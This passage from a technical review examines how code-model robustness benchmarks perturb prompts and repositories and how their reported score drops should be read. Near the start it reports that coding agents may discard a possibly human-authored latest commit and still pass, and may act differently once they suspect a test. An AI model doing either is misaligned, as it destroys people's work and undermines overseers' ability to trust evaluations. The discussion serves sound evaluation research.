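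A benchmark builder could make the rewritten code the repository's only commit, and do the same for the original, so that agents have no earlier version to revert to. But this removes history that developers and agents legitimately use. It may be better to keep the history, record every reset, and report results with and without the runs that included one. Excluding those runs altogether would bias the comparison if the agents that notice strange code are also the more careful ones.

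An agent that recognises artificial code may also conclude that it is being tested and act differently from how it would in real use. An agent that discards the latest commit, which in a real project could be a colleague's work, can still pass all the tests if it then fixes the bug. The run then counts as a success in the resolve rate, despite the lost work.

*SWE-Shift* (2026) tests whether coding agents can still complete a task when the workspace changes partway through. It saves an agent's state mid-task and continues from there twice, once with the workspace unchanged and once after an update. To succeed, the agent has to finish the task and preserve valid work. Across 17 agent systems, agents that succeeded in the unchanged workspace often failed after the update. Both continuations share the same earlier steps, so chance differences in those steps can't affect the comparison. The updates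 matter to the task, so the benchmark measures how well agents adapt to a relevant change, not whether they ignore a harmless one.

### Is a decoy a refactoring?

*A Jagged Frontier* plants strings and methods as decoys. A language model extracts method names and literal strings from the issue, and software inserts dead code containing them. The program behaves the same, so the decoys count as semantics-preserving. However, they are less realistic than a change like swapping two branches, which a developer might make in ordinary work. No developer would add an unread variable containing words from a bug report they hadn't seen.

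The decoys target the words an agent is most likely to search for. Real repositories also contain misleading matches, such as old log messages or abandoned methods, and an agent should cope with them, but those matches end up in the code without regard to the issue. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that the catalogue mixes routine refactorings with stress tests. Their search is random in that it never uses the agent's results, but it does use knowledge of the task.

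Each variant uses three of the 14 transformations, so about 40% of variants should include at least one of the two decoy types, provided the issue supplies a keyword. The published falls are averages over variants with and without decoys. If decoys caused the whole 2.2-point average fall, scores would fall by about 5.5 points on the variants that contain them and not at all on the rest. Reporting the two groups separately would need no new runs and would show whether ordinary refactoring affects these agents at all.

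The model under test also chooses the keywords, so Opus was tested on decoys that it had selected. A model that is better at picking out important terms may get a harder test. Using one fixed model to extract keywords for every model tested would avoid this.

### Rewriting the issue as a chat message

A benchmark can also change the issue instead of the repository. GitHub issues tend to be long and structured, while people often give coding assistants a sentence or two. *Saving SWE-bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2025) uses patterns from real developers' interactions to turn existing repository tasks into short messages like these. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) object that this changes several properties of the issue at once. A lower score could then come from the casual style or from missing information.

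Kim and colleagues separated the two. They first examined 718 requests developers had typed to coding agents. In 88%, the developer only stated the problem, sometimes with a stray detail such as a link. Only 7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and Pro were that sparse. The researchers then used GPT-5.4 to sort the sentences of 381 benchmark issues by the kind of information they contained and rewrite them in a casual style, so that they could remove one kind of information at a time.

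With issues as sparse as the real requests, seven models resolved 6.4 points fewer on average, 9.1 for bug reports and 3.7 for feature requests. Four of the models also attempted the intermediate versions:

| Change to the issue | Average change in resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Bug report: casual style, all information kept | 0.0 points |
| Bug report: also remove reproduction steps, environment and other details | −1.8 |
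| Bug report: also remove the desired behaviour | −8.0 |
| Feature request: casual style, all information kept | −1.8 |
| Feature request: remove the motivation | −3.4 |

Tone seems to have little effect on these agents. No style change had a statistically significant effect on any model, whereas the loss of the desired behaviour had a significant effect on all four. Chen and colleagues got similar results when they reworded issues and had a second model check that no requirement was missing. Two of their three models resolved the same number of issues as before, and the third lost 2.0 points.

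### Does a shorter issue ask for the same patch?

By the standard for reworded prompts, every patch that satisfies the new issue should pass the original tests. Issues that leave out the operating system often meet this standard, but those that leave out the desired behaviour often don't. For example, one short request in *RealSWE* is to fix an error in Sphinx, a documentation tool, that occurs when a glossary contains the same term with different capitalisation. An agent could remove the error by treating "MySQL" and "mysql" as separate terms, or by merging them and dropping the warning, but the hidden tests may accept only one of these fixes.

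*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) adds written requirements and interface details to its tasks. Without them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored much lower, which the paper attributes to tests that accept only a narrow set of valid solutions. Kim and colleagues kept the interface details but merged the requirements into the issue before sorting its sentences. The requirements state the behaviour that the tests check, so in bug reports much of this text probably ended up under "desired behaviour". Part of the 8-point loss may therefore come from withholding requirements that the tests check.

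The original issues aren't complete either. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) found an average of 4.53 requirements per task that the implementation needed but the issue didn't state. Shortening an issue widens this gap. A benchmark builder could screen shortened issues with the scale used in the original screening of SWE-bench. As *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes it, scores of 0 and 1 mean well specified, and 2 and 3 mean underspecified. Raters would have to score the shortened issue without seeing the original.

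The drop under sparse requests still helps anyone choosing an agent, because users do write that way, but it mostly measures how well an agent guesses what the user left out. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) let agents ask for the missing information. It used GPT-4o to summarise issues so heavily that needed details disappeared, then let agents question a simulated user who had the full text. With those answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its resolve rate on full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. The simulated user also had the list of files that needed changing, so some of the recovery may come from information that the original issue didn't contain.

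The prompt in this experiment required the models to ask questions. Without that instruction, they almost never did, even when the summary left out a great deal. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) also starts with a short request and a simulated user who knows the whole issue. Such designs come closer to preserving the task than a short issue alone, because the agent can still obtain the missing requirements.

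### Can running the code absorb a perturbation?

Agents compile and test their code, which might help them fix mistakes that a perturbation causes. For example, if an agent uses a variable's old name after a renaming, the error message points to the mistake. The repository studies above always leave this feedback on, so they can't show how much it helps. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues, 2025) compares results with and without feedback in a simpler system that translates C programs into Rust.

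The system compiles the Rust code, checks it with a linter and then feeds random inputs to both programs to look for differences in output. Any error goes back to the model, which gets at most five attempts. The test set was 50 C files, 30 of them internal automotive code that models are unlikely to have seen in training. On unperturbed files, GPT-4o mini's pass@5 rose from 0.69 with a single attempt to 0.78 after one round of feedback, and then barely improved.

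Weiss and colleagues then applied 51 perturbations, including several of ReCode's, and averaged the results over random sets of 20. Without feedback, pass@5 was 0.01 lower than on the original files, and with feedback it was practically the same. They count this as a further benefit of feedback, but there was hardly any loss to repair. The average number of attempts was 2.1 both with and without perturbations, so feedback doesn't seem to have fixed many extra mistakes.

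Even the loss of 0.01 may have another cause, because technical errors, such as failures in setting up the comparison, were slightly more common on perturbed files. Pass@5 also hides small effects, since it counts a task as solved if any of five runs succeeds. Translation did become noticeably harder under one perturbation, in which a language model moved blocks of code into new functions, perhaps because this made the control flow more complex.

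Translating several perturbed variants of a file and keeping any result that passed the checks raised pass@5 by up to 9% over repeated runs on the original. A system with a reliable checker can pick the best result across variants, whereas ReCode's worst-case score counts differences between them as a weakness.

A repository agent rarely has such a checker. The translator can compare its output with the original C program on any input, whereas an agent fixing a bug normally doesn't have access to the tests that define the fix. It also has to interpret the failures it does see. Kimi had correct feedback from a failing pytest test and still attributed the failure to the perturbation. To measure how much feedback reduces the drop in performance on rewritten repositories, an evaluator would have to run the same agent on the original and rewritten versions, with and without permission to execute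 code, and compare the two drops.

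## Finding the cause of a drop in score

If a model still scores lower on the perturbed prompts after repeated runs have ruled out chance and reviewers have removed the invalid variants, the drop can have several causes. It is usually attributed to sensitivity to surface form, meaning that the model depends on details of wording or layout that don't affect the task. The model may also have seen the original task in training and remembered a solution. The variant may be harder for people as well as models. Or the original answer may have been wrong and passed only because the tests were weak.

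A further experiment can help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Control | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to surface form | Make the same change to tasks written after the model's training data ends | The score falls there too, although programmers do equally well on both versions |
| Memory of the original task | Compare the fall on old public tasks with the fall on new tasks of similar difficulty | The fall is larger on the old tasks |
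| A harder variant | Give each version to a different group of programmers | People also take longer or make more mistakes on the variant |
| Weak tests | Run the saved answers against stricter tests | The original answer fails |

Weak tests are the easiest cause to check for, because the check needs no new answers from the model. ReCode counted CodeGen's `remove_lowercase` as correct, although it would also delete digits. If a model writes a different wrong program for the perturbed prompt and the tests catch that one, the benchmark counts a loss even though the original program was already wrong. Suppose a model solves 100 tasks and loses 20 of them under perturbation. Stricter tests then reject ten of the original answers, eight of them on tasks in the lost group, and change no other verdict. The model really solved 90 tasks and lost 12 of them, so the drop is 13%, not 20%. The perturbed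 answers also need to be run on the stricter tests, because weak tests can miss a loss by passing a wrong answer.

The effect of difficulty is harder to isolate. Placeholder names slow down human readers too, and an inserted `if` adds a step for anyone tracing the code. Using new tasks doesn't solve this problem, because a harder variant lowers the score on those too. *Learned or Memorized?* suggests comparing models with programmers but leaves this to future work. In such a comparison, each programmer should see only one version of a task, because the first version would give away the second.

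### Does a sharp fall reveal memory?

HumanEval and MBPP have been public since 2021. *CODEMORPH* (Rao, Zhao et al., 2025) cites two earlier studies that found data leakage in both, meaning that models had trained on some of the test material. A model that has memorised a task may retrieve the answer only when the prompt uses the exact wording, so even a light paraphrase could make it fail.

*Learned or Memorized?* turns this idea into a measurement. Its motivating example is text completion by GPT-4o, which collapsed abruptly when the researchers corrupted a famous Shakespeare poem but declined gradually on a recent BBC article. For code, they made five increasingly strong changes to each input. They paraphrased descriptions, and in tasks that start from code they gave more and more variables random names. The model answered each version three times. If $m_j$ is the average score at strength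 $j$, with $j = 0$ for the original, the sensitivity of a task is the largest fall from one strength to the next:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_j\,(m_j - m_{j+1})$$

The results cover eight open models and 19 benchmarks:

| Benchmarks | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Code generation, most models and benchmarks | below 0.4 |
| Code generation, StarCoder on APPS | about 0.8 |
| Test generation | 0.4–0.7 |
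| Program repair, Defects4J | 0.2–0.4 |
| Program repair, other benchmarks | 0.5–0.8 |
| Vulnerability detection, CVEFixes | below 0.1 |
| Vulnerability detection, other benchmarks | 0.4–0.8 |
| Code summarisation | below 0.3 |

Researchers have long suspected that Defects4J and CVEFixes leaked into training data. The paper presents their low scores as a sign that models have learned to generalise, but it also suggests that if an example appears very often in training, a model may learn to tolerate small changes to it without understanding it. A high score is also ambiguous, since the paper attributes it to either memorisation or "knowledge gaps". So neither a low score nor a high one can distinguish memorisation from fragility.

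The formula also gives a sensitivity of zero to a model that fails every version of a task, and to one that labels every function vulnerable. Chance raises the score, because the formula keeps the largest of five noisy drops. With pass/fail scoring, a model that solved each version half the time, regardless of wording, would have an average sensitivity of about 0.5. The study's low sampling temperature makes answers vary less than in this example, but the bias remains.

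StarCoder's result on APPS is the study's best evidence of memorization, because the paper lists APPS among the model's training data. But the paper also lists CodeContest, and StarCoder was much less sensitive on CodeContest and the other benchmarks than on APPS, so including a benchmark in the training data evidently doesn't guarantee high sensitivity.

### Files from a model's own training data

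Rao and colleagues tested StarCoder on 100 files from The Stack, its published training dataset, so they didn't have to guess what the model had seen. They used 20 files in each of five languages and had the model fill in one, three or five missing lines. People then judged whether the result did the same thing as the original code.

A GPT-4 model perturbed the files with 26 kinds of change, from renaming variables to moving an `if` condition into its own function. Each result had to pass a compiler or syntax check, and at least two of three other language models had to judge it equivalent to the code before the change. The researchers then audited the variants by hand. Single changes had little effect on StarCoder, which still completed 94.3% of the variants correctly when the researchers applied each of the 26 changes separately to one Python file and one Go file.

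They therefore combined changes over as many as 15 rounds. A search program kept a change only if it didn't make the code more similar to the original, and favoured the kinds of change that had reduced similarity most. StarCoder's accuracy fell by 24.67 percentage points on average. For Python and Go, Rao and colleagues also tried choosing the changes at random:

| Missing lines | Python: original | Python: random changes | Python: search | Go: original | Go: random changes | Go: search |
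|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 35% | 65% | 60% | 35% |
| 3 | 45% | 30% | 20% | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 15% | 35% | 25% | 5% |

Each language has 20 files, so one file accounts for five points of accuracy. Rao and colleagues conclude that making code less similar to the original mitigates data leakage. But fifteen rounds of rewriting can also make code more unusual and harder to follow, whether or not the model has seen it. The experiment has no comparison group of files absent from StarCoder's training data. If accuracy on such files also fell by 25 points, memorization would explain none of the drop.

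The original scores are another reason for doubt. StarCoder filled five-line gaps correctly in only a quarter of the Python files, so it can't have memorised most of them word for word. The rewriting also made some tasks harder and others easier. StarCoder solved some Java tasks only after the rewriting, perhaps because calling a ready-made function is easier than writing out a compound condition.

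### Familiar names in SWE-bench

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (September 2026), Chen and colleagues first tested what models remember about SWE-bench Verified. They gave each model an issue's identifier and a few pieces of its description, with no access to the repository. Experts then revealed more of the description in stages and checked the model's answers for details it had not yet been given. For every model tested, more than 65% of the issues showed clear evidence of leakage, and for more than 18% the model recalled parts of the actual patch or tests. The 18% figure is more reliable, because a model that knows Django well might name the right file without having seen the issue but is much less likely to guess the wording of a patch.

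They then changed the tasks at four levels. The first rewords the issue, which made little difference, as the section on repositories reports. The second renames the project's own files, classes and functions. The third reorders definitions within a file, and the fourth rewrites code without changing its behaviour. To save computation, they applied the last two only to the files or code that the reference patch touches. Agents worked on three differently altered versions of each issue. These are the resolve rates and the points lost:

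| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original repositories | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Names changed | −7.4 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
| Definitions reordered | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Code near the fix rewritten | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| All four levels | −8.4 | −11.2 | −6.0 |

Rewriting the code that the patch edits lowered scores by less than three points. The drop should have been much larger if agents mainly reproduced remembered patches, because the remembered text would no longer fit. Changing names had a larger effect, apparently because agents use names to navigate the repository. More than 80% of the extra actions on altered repositories were navigating, searching, reading and probing the code. On one Django issue, where the folder `django/db/models/fields/` became `storage_engine/object_models/entries/`, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and submitted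 the same patch.

New names can also make a task harder in themselves. One example changes `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite`, which no longer tells a reader that the class has to do with queries. To find out whether the changes made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues created after its release. Their comparison amounts to subtracting the fall on new tasks from the fall on old ones:

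$$\text{memory effect} = (N_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{old}}) - (N_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{new}})$$

$N$ is the score on the original versions and $P$ is the score on the perturbed ones. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8% to 35.6% on the old issues but scored 17.27% on both versions of the new ones, so the estimated effect is the full 11.2-point drop.

That estimate is much less certain than it looks. The model scored 17.27% on the new issues, which is about 19 of 110. A drop of 11.2 points would have removed 12 of those 19 successes, which would have been obvious. But on the old issues the model lost 24% of its successes, and the same proportion of 19 is only four or five. Run-to-run variation could easily hide a loss that small. The new issues were also much harder for this model, and the few it solved may be ones in which names hardly matter.

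The amount of work the agent does is stronger evidence, because it includes failed runs. The number of actions rose by 76% on the old issues and 8% on the new ones, so familiarity does seem to save the agent work. Chen and colleagues observed that even among the new issues, the work increased more in popular, long-established projects. The model can't have memorised those issues, so it was probably relying on its knowledge of the projects. Unlike a leaked answer, knowledge of where things are in a project such as Django is useful to a developer who uses the agent there.

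The recall test could help separate the two. If leaked answers cause the drop, a model's score should fall more on issues whose patches it can recall than on equally difficult issues from the same project whose patches it can't. Chen and colleagues ran Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite only on the 300 issues with the strongest evidence of leakage, where its score fell from 56.7% to 42.3%, the largest drop in the study. They didn't run it on the other 200, so nobody knows whether its score would have fallen less there.

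### When almost every original answer is correct

Very high scores on old benchmarks may reflect memorization, and they also leave little room to measure differences. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 95.24% (about 156 of 164 tasks) on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests per problem. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.15%. MBPP scores for the newest models are harder to find, and the highest achievable score is probably lower because some of its problem statements are ambiguous.

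SWE-bench Verified is filling up too. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) lists GPT-4o at 33.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 87.6%.

When the nominal score is close to 100%, dividing by it changes almost nothing, so Robust Drop is nearly the same as the number of points lost. A small drop also becomes easier to achieve. Suppose a perturbation halves a model's odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures, on tasks of equal difficulty:

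| Score on original prompts | Score on variants | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% | 33% |
| 80% | 66.7% | 17% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 5% |
| 99% | 98.0% | 1% |

The perturbation reduces the odds of solving a task by the same factor in every row, but the drop shrinks from 33% to 1% because the tasks become easier for the model. A strong model's small drop on HumanEval may therefore reflect how easy the tasks are more than how robust the model is. Its score could fall much further on problems that it solves only half the time.

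Minor faults in the benchmark also start to account for most of the drop. If five of HumanEval's 164 tasks have an invalid variant, a model that follows every prompt perfectly shows a worst-case drop of 3%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports that GPT-5.4 solved 96.95% of the HumanEval+ tasks at least once in five attempts but only 88.41% on all five. Chance alone would therefore still produce a worst-case drop of a few per cent, even if the five prompts were identical.

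The remedy is to perturb tasks that current models solve perhaps 30% to 80% of the time. Using new tasks also reduces the problem of memorization.

### Training on the benchmark's own changes

A small drop can also be misleading. ReCode's code and perturbed prompts are public, so a developer can train a model on the same changes the benchmark uses. The model may then handle those changes well but be no better prepared for others.

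In CodeFort, Zhang and colleagues found that perturbed training can make models much more robust than fine-tuning on ordinary code does. For the 6-billion-parameter CodeGen model, it raised the average Robust Pass over ReCode's four categories from 20.19% to 29.56% and reduced Robust Drop from 57.29% to 35.09%. The model's score on nominal prompts fell by 1.7 points, from 47.27% to 45.54%, while the score of the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, rose by a point.

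Zhang and colleagues hope that the models will generalise to other benchmarks, but they tested them on ReCode, whose changes the training data already included. One of their results suggests that generalisation may be limited. The score on syntax changes rose from 2.58% to 27.70%, while the score on function-name changes barely moved, from 22.18% to 22.53%. ReCode alters function names with some of the same typos and synonyms that it uses in docstrings, so one might expect training on altered docstrings to help. Zhang and colleagues think the function-name score barely moved because such changes were rare in the training data. If so, the model needed training on that particular kind of change.

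Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* by fine-tuning models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on about 30,000 programming instructions, either unchanged or altered with nine of ReCode's ten docstring transformations. The relative drop on HumanEval, averaged over the models, was 78.2% before fine-tuning, 12.8% after fine-tuning on the unchanged instructions and 8.2% after fine-tuning on the altered ones.

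Ordinary fine-tuning, which used instructions without deliberate perturbations, produced most of the improvement on perturbed prompts. It raised average pass@1 on them from 6.2% to 26.3%, while perturbed fine-tuning raised it to 26.8%. On clean prompts, perturbed fine-tuning scored 29.9% and ordinary fine-tuning 30.9%. Perturbed fine-tuning therefore had a smaller relative drop, but these averages imply that about two-thirds of that advantage came from its lower clean score.

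The original 78.2% is suspicious. StarCoderBase-1B's score fell from 15.3% to 3.4% when the docstring was only put in a different tense or translated into another language and back. In ReCode, changing the docstring to the past tense did not lower CodeGen-16B-mono's score. Any instruction training repairs the collapse, so the cause might be the format of the perturbed prompts or the point at which the software cut off the answers.

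For the same small model, Liu and colleagues report what happens when the training and test perturbations differ. Each figure is pass@1 on HumanEval:

| Fine-tuning data | Clean prompts | Character changes | Word changes | Sentence changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 21.3% | 14.3% | 18.4% | 18.9% |
| Character changes | 17.9% | 15.6% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| Word changes | 17.1% | 14.5% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
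| Sentence changes | 20.7% | 15.2% | 17.6% | 20.0% |
| All three kinds | 20.2% | 16.6% | 18.5% | 19.2% |

In six of these results, the model was trained on one kind of change and tested on another. In four of them, it solved fewer tasks than after ordinary fine-tuning, and in the other two it gained less than a point. Training on a single kind of change lowered the score on clean prompts by 0.6 to 4.2 points. Mixed training did better, but it included every kind of change in the test. One point is fewer than two HumanEval tasks, so the small differences mean little, but there is no sign of a general gain in robustness.

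A model's relative drop can shrink even when it solves fewer perturbed tasks. After training on word changes, the model's drop under sentence changes was 1.75%, compared with 11.27% after ordinary fine-tuning, but it solved only 16.8% of the perturbed tasks, compared with 18.9%. Reports of a robustness gain from training should therefore give the pass rates on both the original and perturbed tasks alongside the drop.

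To detect this kind of training in a finished model, an evaluator can keep some transformations private and compare the model's drop in score on these with its drop on the public ones, using the same tasks. For example, a model trained on ReCode's dead loops might still fail when an unused helper function is added. The private transformations should be about as disruptive as the public ones for models that predate the suite. Otherwise, a larger drop on the private set may only mean that its transformations are harder.

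## Where the suites disagree and why

Published results on the robustness of code models can look incompatible. ReCode's average loss from changing a docstring is about 61%, while *NLPerturbator*, which also rewords programming tasks, reports losses of around 5%. Syntax changes cause the largest losses in one suite, but wording changes cause losses at least as large in another. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers combine their results in different ways, and recombining the published figures removes that part.

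### How large is the effect?

ReCode's 61% covers all its docstring changes on HumanEval, while NLPerturbator's 4.8% to 6.1% covers only instructions turned into questions. NLPerturbator's average loss on HumanEval across all 21 of its changes was about 2.8%.

The most obvious difference is the scoring. ReCode counts a task as lost if the model fails any of its 38 docstring variants, while *NLPerturbator* averages over variants. If every lost task failed on just one variant, a worst-case drop of 61% would correspond to an average loss of only 1.6% per variant. If every lost task failed on all 38, the average loss would also be 61%. (Both figures ignore tasks that the model solves only after a change.)

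Results for single transformations narrow this range. For CodeGen-16B-mono, the drops for eight of the ten docstring transformations imply an average loss of 7% to 33% per variant. The lower end is close to *NLPerturbator*'s figures.

*A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* gives more direct evidence, because it applies two pass marks to ReCode's docstring changes. The average drop was 55% when a model had to pass all five variants from a transformation, but 18% when three out of five were enough. The stricter pass mark therefore accounts for two-thirds of the 55% drop.

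Manual repair could explain some of the rest. *NLPerturbator* rewrote the prompts that looked unnatural, about 13% of the HumanEval variants. If models had failed every one of these without the repair, the average drop would have been about 16% instead of 2.8%. The true effect is probably much smaller, since models can solve many odd-looking prompts.

Differences in sampling explain less of the disagreement. Averaging 15 answers per prompt, as Chen and colleagues did, makes a result steadier but doesn't bias it up or down. Sampling more answers can change a worst-case score, but in ReCode's test, going from one answer to 100 lowered the drop by only six points.

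The choice of models also matters, but probably not enough to explain a tenfold gap. InCoder-6B is in both studies, and it had the largest drop in *NLPerturbator*, about 21% on MBPP. Zhang and colleagues ran ReCode's syntax changes on StarCoder and WizardCoder, newer models that Chen and colleagues also tested, and both still lost more than 80%.

These factors also interact, since an invalid variant lowers a worst-case score far more than an average. To separate the causes, someone would have to run the same models on both sets of prompts, repeat the nominal prompts and keep the result for every variant. They could then average ReCode's results and take the worst of *NLPerturbator*'s. Until someone does this, we can't say whether the two suites agree, though they don't contradict each other.

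### ReCode in Java, C++ and JavaScript

The multi-language study is the fullest attempt to repeat ReCode outside Python. It takes its tasks from HumanEval-X, which has the 164 HumanEval problems in several languages, and its tests from EvalPlus, which adds many edge cases to HumanEval. Three researchers each translated the tests into a different language, leaving out those that depend on Python features such as mixed-type lists or integers of unlimited size.

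On average, 748 tests per task remained for Java, 723 for C++ and 710 for JavaScript, compared with 7 or 8 in HumanEval-X. The extra tests showed that some reference solutions were wrong or too slow, and the team rewrote 30 to 50 of them in each language.

The models' average score on unperturbed prompts fell by only about one point with the larger suite, which has a hundred times as many tests. Oddly, all 12 unperturbed scores for the two newest models fell by exactly two points. CodeGen-2B's Java score rose from 13% to 14%, which shouldn't happen if the larger suite includes the original tests and both suites were run on the same answers. Anyone using these figures to argue that weak tests hardly matter should first check them against the released data.

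The six models are InCoder with 1 and 6 billion parameters, CodeGen-multi with 2 and 6 billion, Magicoder-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Each transformation produced five versions of every prompt. These are the average drops over the six models, calculated from the study's results, when all five versions must pass:

| Part of the prompt changed | Java | C++ | JavaScript | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
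| Docstring | 62% | 49% | 55% | 55% |
| Function name | 54% | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Code syntax | 38% | 57% | 40% | 45% |
| Code format | 30% | 42% | 26% | 33% |

The paper concludes that Java is the most resilient language and C++ the most fragile. The averages only partly support this. C++ has the largest drops when the code changes, but Java has the largest drops when the docstring or function name changes.

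Some of these drops are based on very few tasks. InCoder-1B's 88% docstring drop in Java, for example, is based on the roughly four tasks it solved from the description alone. The C++ baseline for code changes is also suspiciously low, so something may be wrong with the C++ prompts. Adding half the solution to the prompt raised the four older models' scores from 2–15% to 32–56% in Java, but only from 8–13% to 9–20% in C++.

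Some scores drop so sharply under format changes that the drops look more like software faults than fragility in the models. Splitting the longest line of Java code cut CodeGen-6B's score from 55% to 3%, but InCoder-6B's only from 45% to 39%. Turning the docstring into comment lines cut InCoder-6B's JavaScript score from 44% to 2%, but InCoder-1B's by only one point. The study's software ends a JavaScript answer at the second comment block, so a change that adds comments could interfere with that rule.

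Chance probably inflates the drops as well. The paper calls its evaluation greedy, but it also gives a sampling temperature of 0.2 and says that answers to identical prompts can differ. There is only one way to put a docstring in the past tense, so all five prompts should be identical. This change did not lower CodeGen-16B-mono's score in ReCode, which tested it once per task. Here it lowered Magicoder's score by 19% in Java, 21% in C++ and 27% in JavaScript. If Magicoder solved each of these tasks 95% of the time regardless of tense, chance alone would produce a drop of about 19%.

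The team also tried to undo the damage by asking Magicoder to correct the spelling and grammar of the perturbed docstrings before writing the code:

| Language | Failed before the correction, passed after | Passed before the correction, failed after |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 7.4% | 5.8% |
| C++ | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| JavaScript | 11.7% | 4.6% |

In Java and C++, the gains barely exceed the losses, and reruns without correction would also produce some gains and losses. Only JavaScript shows a clear net gain. The correction did little for docstrings perturbed by synonyms or back-translation because, according to the paper, they are already grammatical and give the model nothing to fix.

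Two raters scored 300 pairs of prompts at about 0.95 out of 1 for similarity of meaning. Their agreement beyond chance was low (kappa between 0.06 and 0.26), so the ratings are only weak evidence that the variants are valid.

### Which change does the most damage?

ReCode finds that syntax changes harm code models most. The multi-language study finds that "semantic" changes, meaning changes to docstrings and function names, are at least as harmful. In its averages, docstring changes are more harmful than syntax changes, 55% to 45%.

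But the two studies calculate a category's drop differently. ReCode applies its worst-case rule to a whole category at once, while the multi-language study averages the drops for single transformations. Averaging dilutes the effect of dead-code insertion, which dominates ReCode's syntax result.

Recombining the published results changes the order:

| Results and how they are combined | Docstring drop | Syntax drop |
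|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B-mono in ReCode, every variant must pass | 58% | 71% |
| The same model, average of single transformations | at least about 20% | 18% |
| Multi-language study, average of single transformations, five of five must pass | 55% | 45% |
| The same study, three of five must pass | 18% | 25% |

(For the second row, results for two docstring transformations are missing, and the figure assumes that they caused no drop at all.)

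Averaging ReCode's own results for its largest model therefore puts docstrings first. In the multi-language study, lowering the pass mark is enough to put syntax first. Under ReCode's rule, that study's syntax drop would be at least 87%, because dead code alone averages that much. Its docstring drop would be at least 70%, but the exact size depends on whether different transformations break the same tasks.

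The rankings conflict mostly because of how the scores are calculated. The categories are also not fully comparable, because they have different numbers of variants and different baselines. Magicoder solved 63% of the Java tasks from the description alone and 86% when also given half the solution, so its docstring and syntax drops are measured from different sets of solved tasks.

Inserting dead code may have made some Java prompts invalid. Magicoder's Java score fell from 86% to 4% after the insertion. The study's JavaScript example puts a statement inside `while (false)`, which is legal in JavaScript, but a Java compiler rejects such a loop because its body is unreachable. If the software inserted the same loop into Java prompts, no model could have completed them correctly. Compiling each prompt with the rest of its reference solution would show whether this happened.

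The studies agree more about which types of rewording hurt models most. In ReCode, random capitals and typos hurt CodeGen-16B-mono more than back-translation did. The multi-language study found the same order, with average drops of 66% for capitals, 59% for typos and 45% for back-translation. Romanou and colleagues, who mostly tested models on multiple-choice questions, also found that most models were hurt far more by character and word errors than by fluent paraphrases. They suggest that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

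### Do larger models hold up better?

Wang and colleagues reported that Robust Pass rises with model size, but the conclusion of the multi-language study is that size doesn't reliably help. That study has two pairs of models that differ mainly in size, InCoder (1 and 6 billion parameters) and CodeGen-multi (2 and 6 billion), giving 24 comparisons across three languages and four categories.

| Measure | Larger model better | Smaller model better | Tie |
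|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Pass | 19 | 4 | 1 |
| Robust Drop | 13 | 10 | 1 |

The study's Robust Pass results mostly agree with ReCode's, and all four exceptions are results for CodeGen in Java. The larger models have almost no advantage on Robust Drop, which is also true of ReCode's own figures for CodeGen.

The first result is relevant to choosing a model for its output, and the second to studying whether making models larger fixes their fragility. Neither study settles that question for today's much larger models, because the largest model in either study has only 16 billion parameters.

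Romanou and colleagues extend the comparison to 70 billion parameters, though only on multiple-choice tests. Averaged over four groups of changes, Llama 3.1 lost 11.5 points with 8 billion parameters and 5.7 with 70 billion. Qwen 3 lost 4.6 points with 4 billion, 6.6 with 8 billion and 3.6 with 32 billion. Size seems to help Llama, but the 8-billion Qwen model lost more than the 4-billion one.

### Which model is most robust?

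*Brittlebench*, the suite that Romanou and colleagues built, includes HumanEval results for two models:

| Change to the prompt | Qwen-32B, tasks solved | Llama-3.3-70B, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Typos, split or merged words and similar errors | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt | 30.7% | 36.8% |
| An added persona, emotional appeal or explanation | 17.8% | 40.2% |
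| Average over all changes | 16.5% | 26.3% |

Llama scores higher than Qwen in every row, but it isn't clearly the more robust model. Both lose about 21 points overall, which is 45% of Llama's original score and 56% of Qwen's. Qwen is more robust to padding but much less robust to added text.

Performance collapses under word-level errors, a far larger drop than any ReCode found for typos. In one failure, a model wrote `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which has the right logic but broken names. Romanou and colleagues explain that models copy the errors from the prompt into their code.

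But the test is also much harsher than ReCode's. By default, it gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, whereas ReCode changes 5% of characters and protects the names in the code. Romanou and colleagues describe protecting mathematical expressions but don't mention protecting function headers. If the software also split the names in a header, even a perfect completion couldn't run.

Their check on meaning doesn't rule this out, because all 2,400 perturbed questions it covered came from the six multiple-choice benchmarks and none came from HumanEval. A language model judged that 99.8% of those questions kept all the crucial information, and its verdicts agreed with those of human experts 94% of the time.

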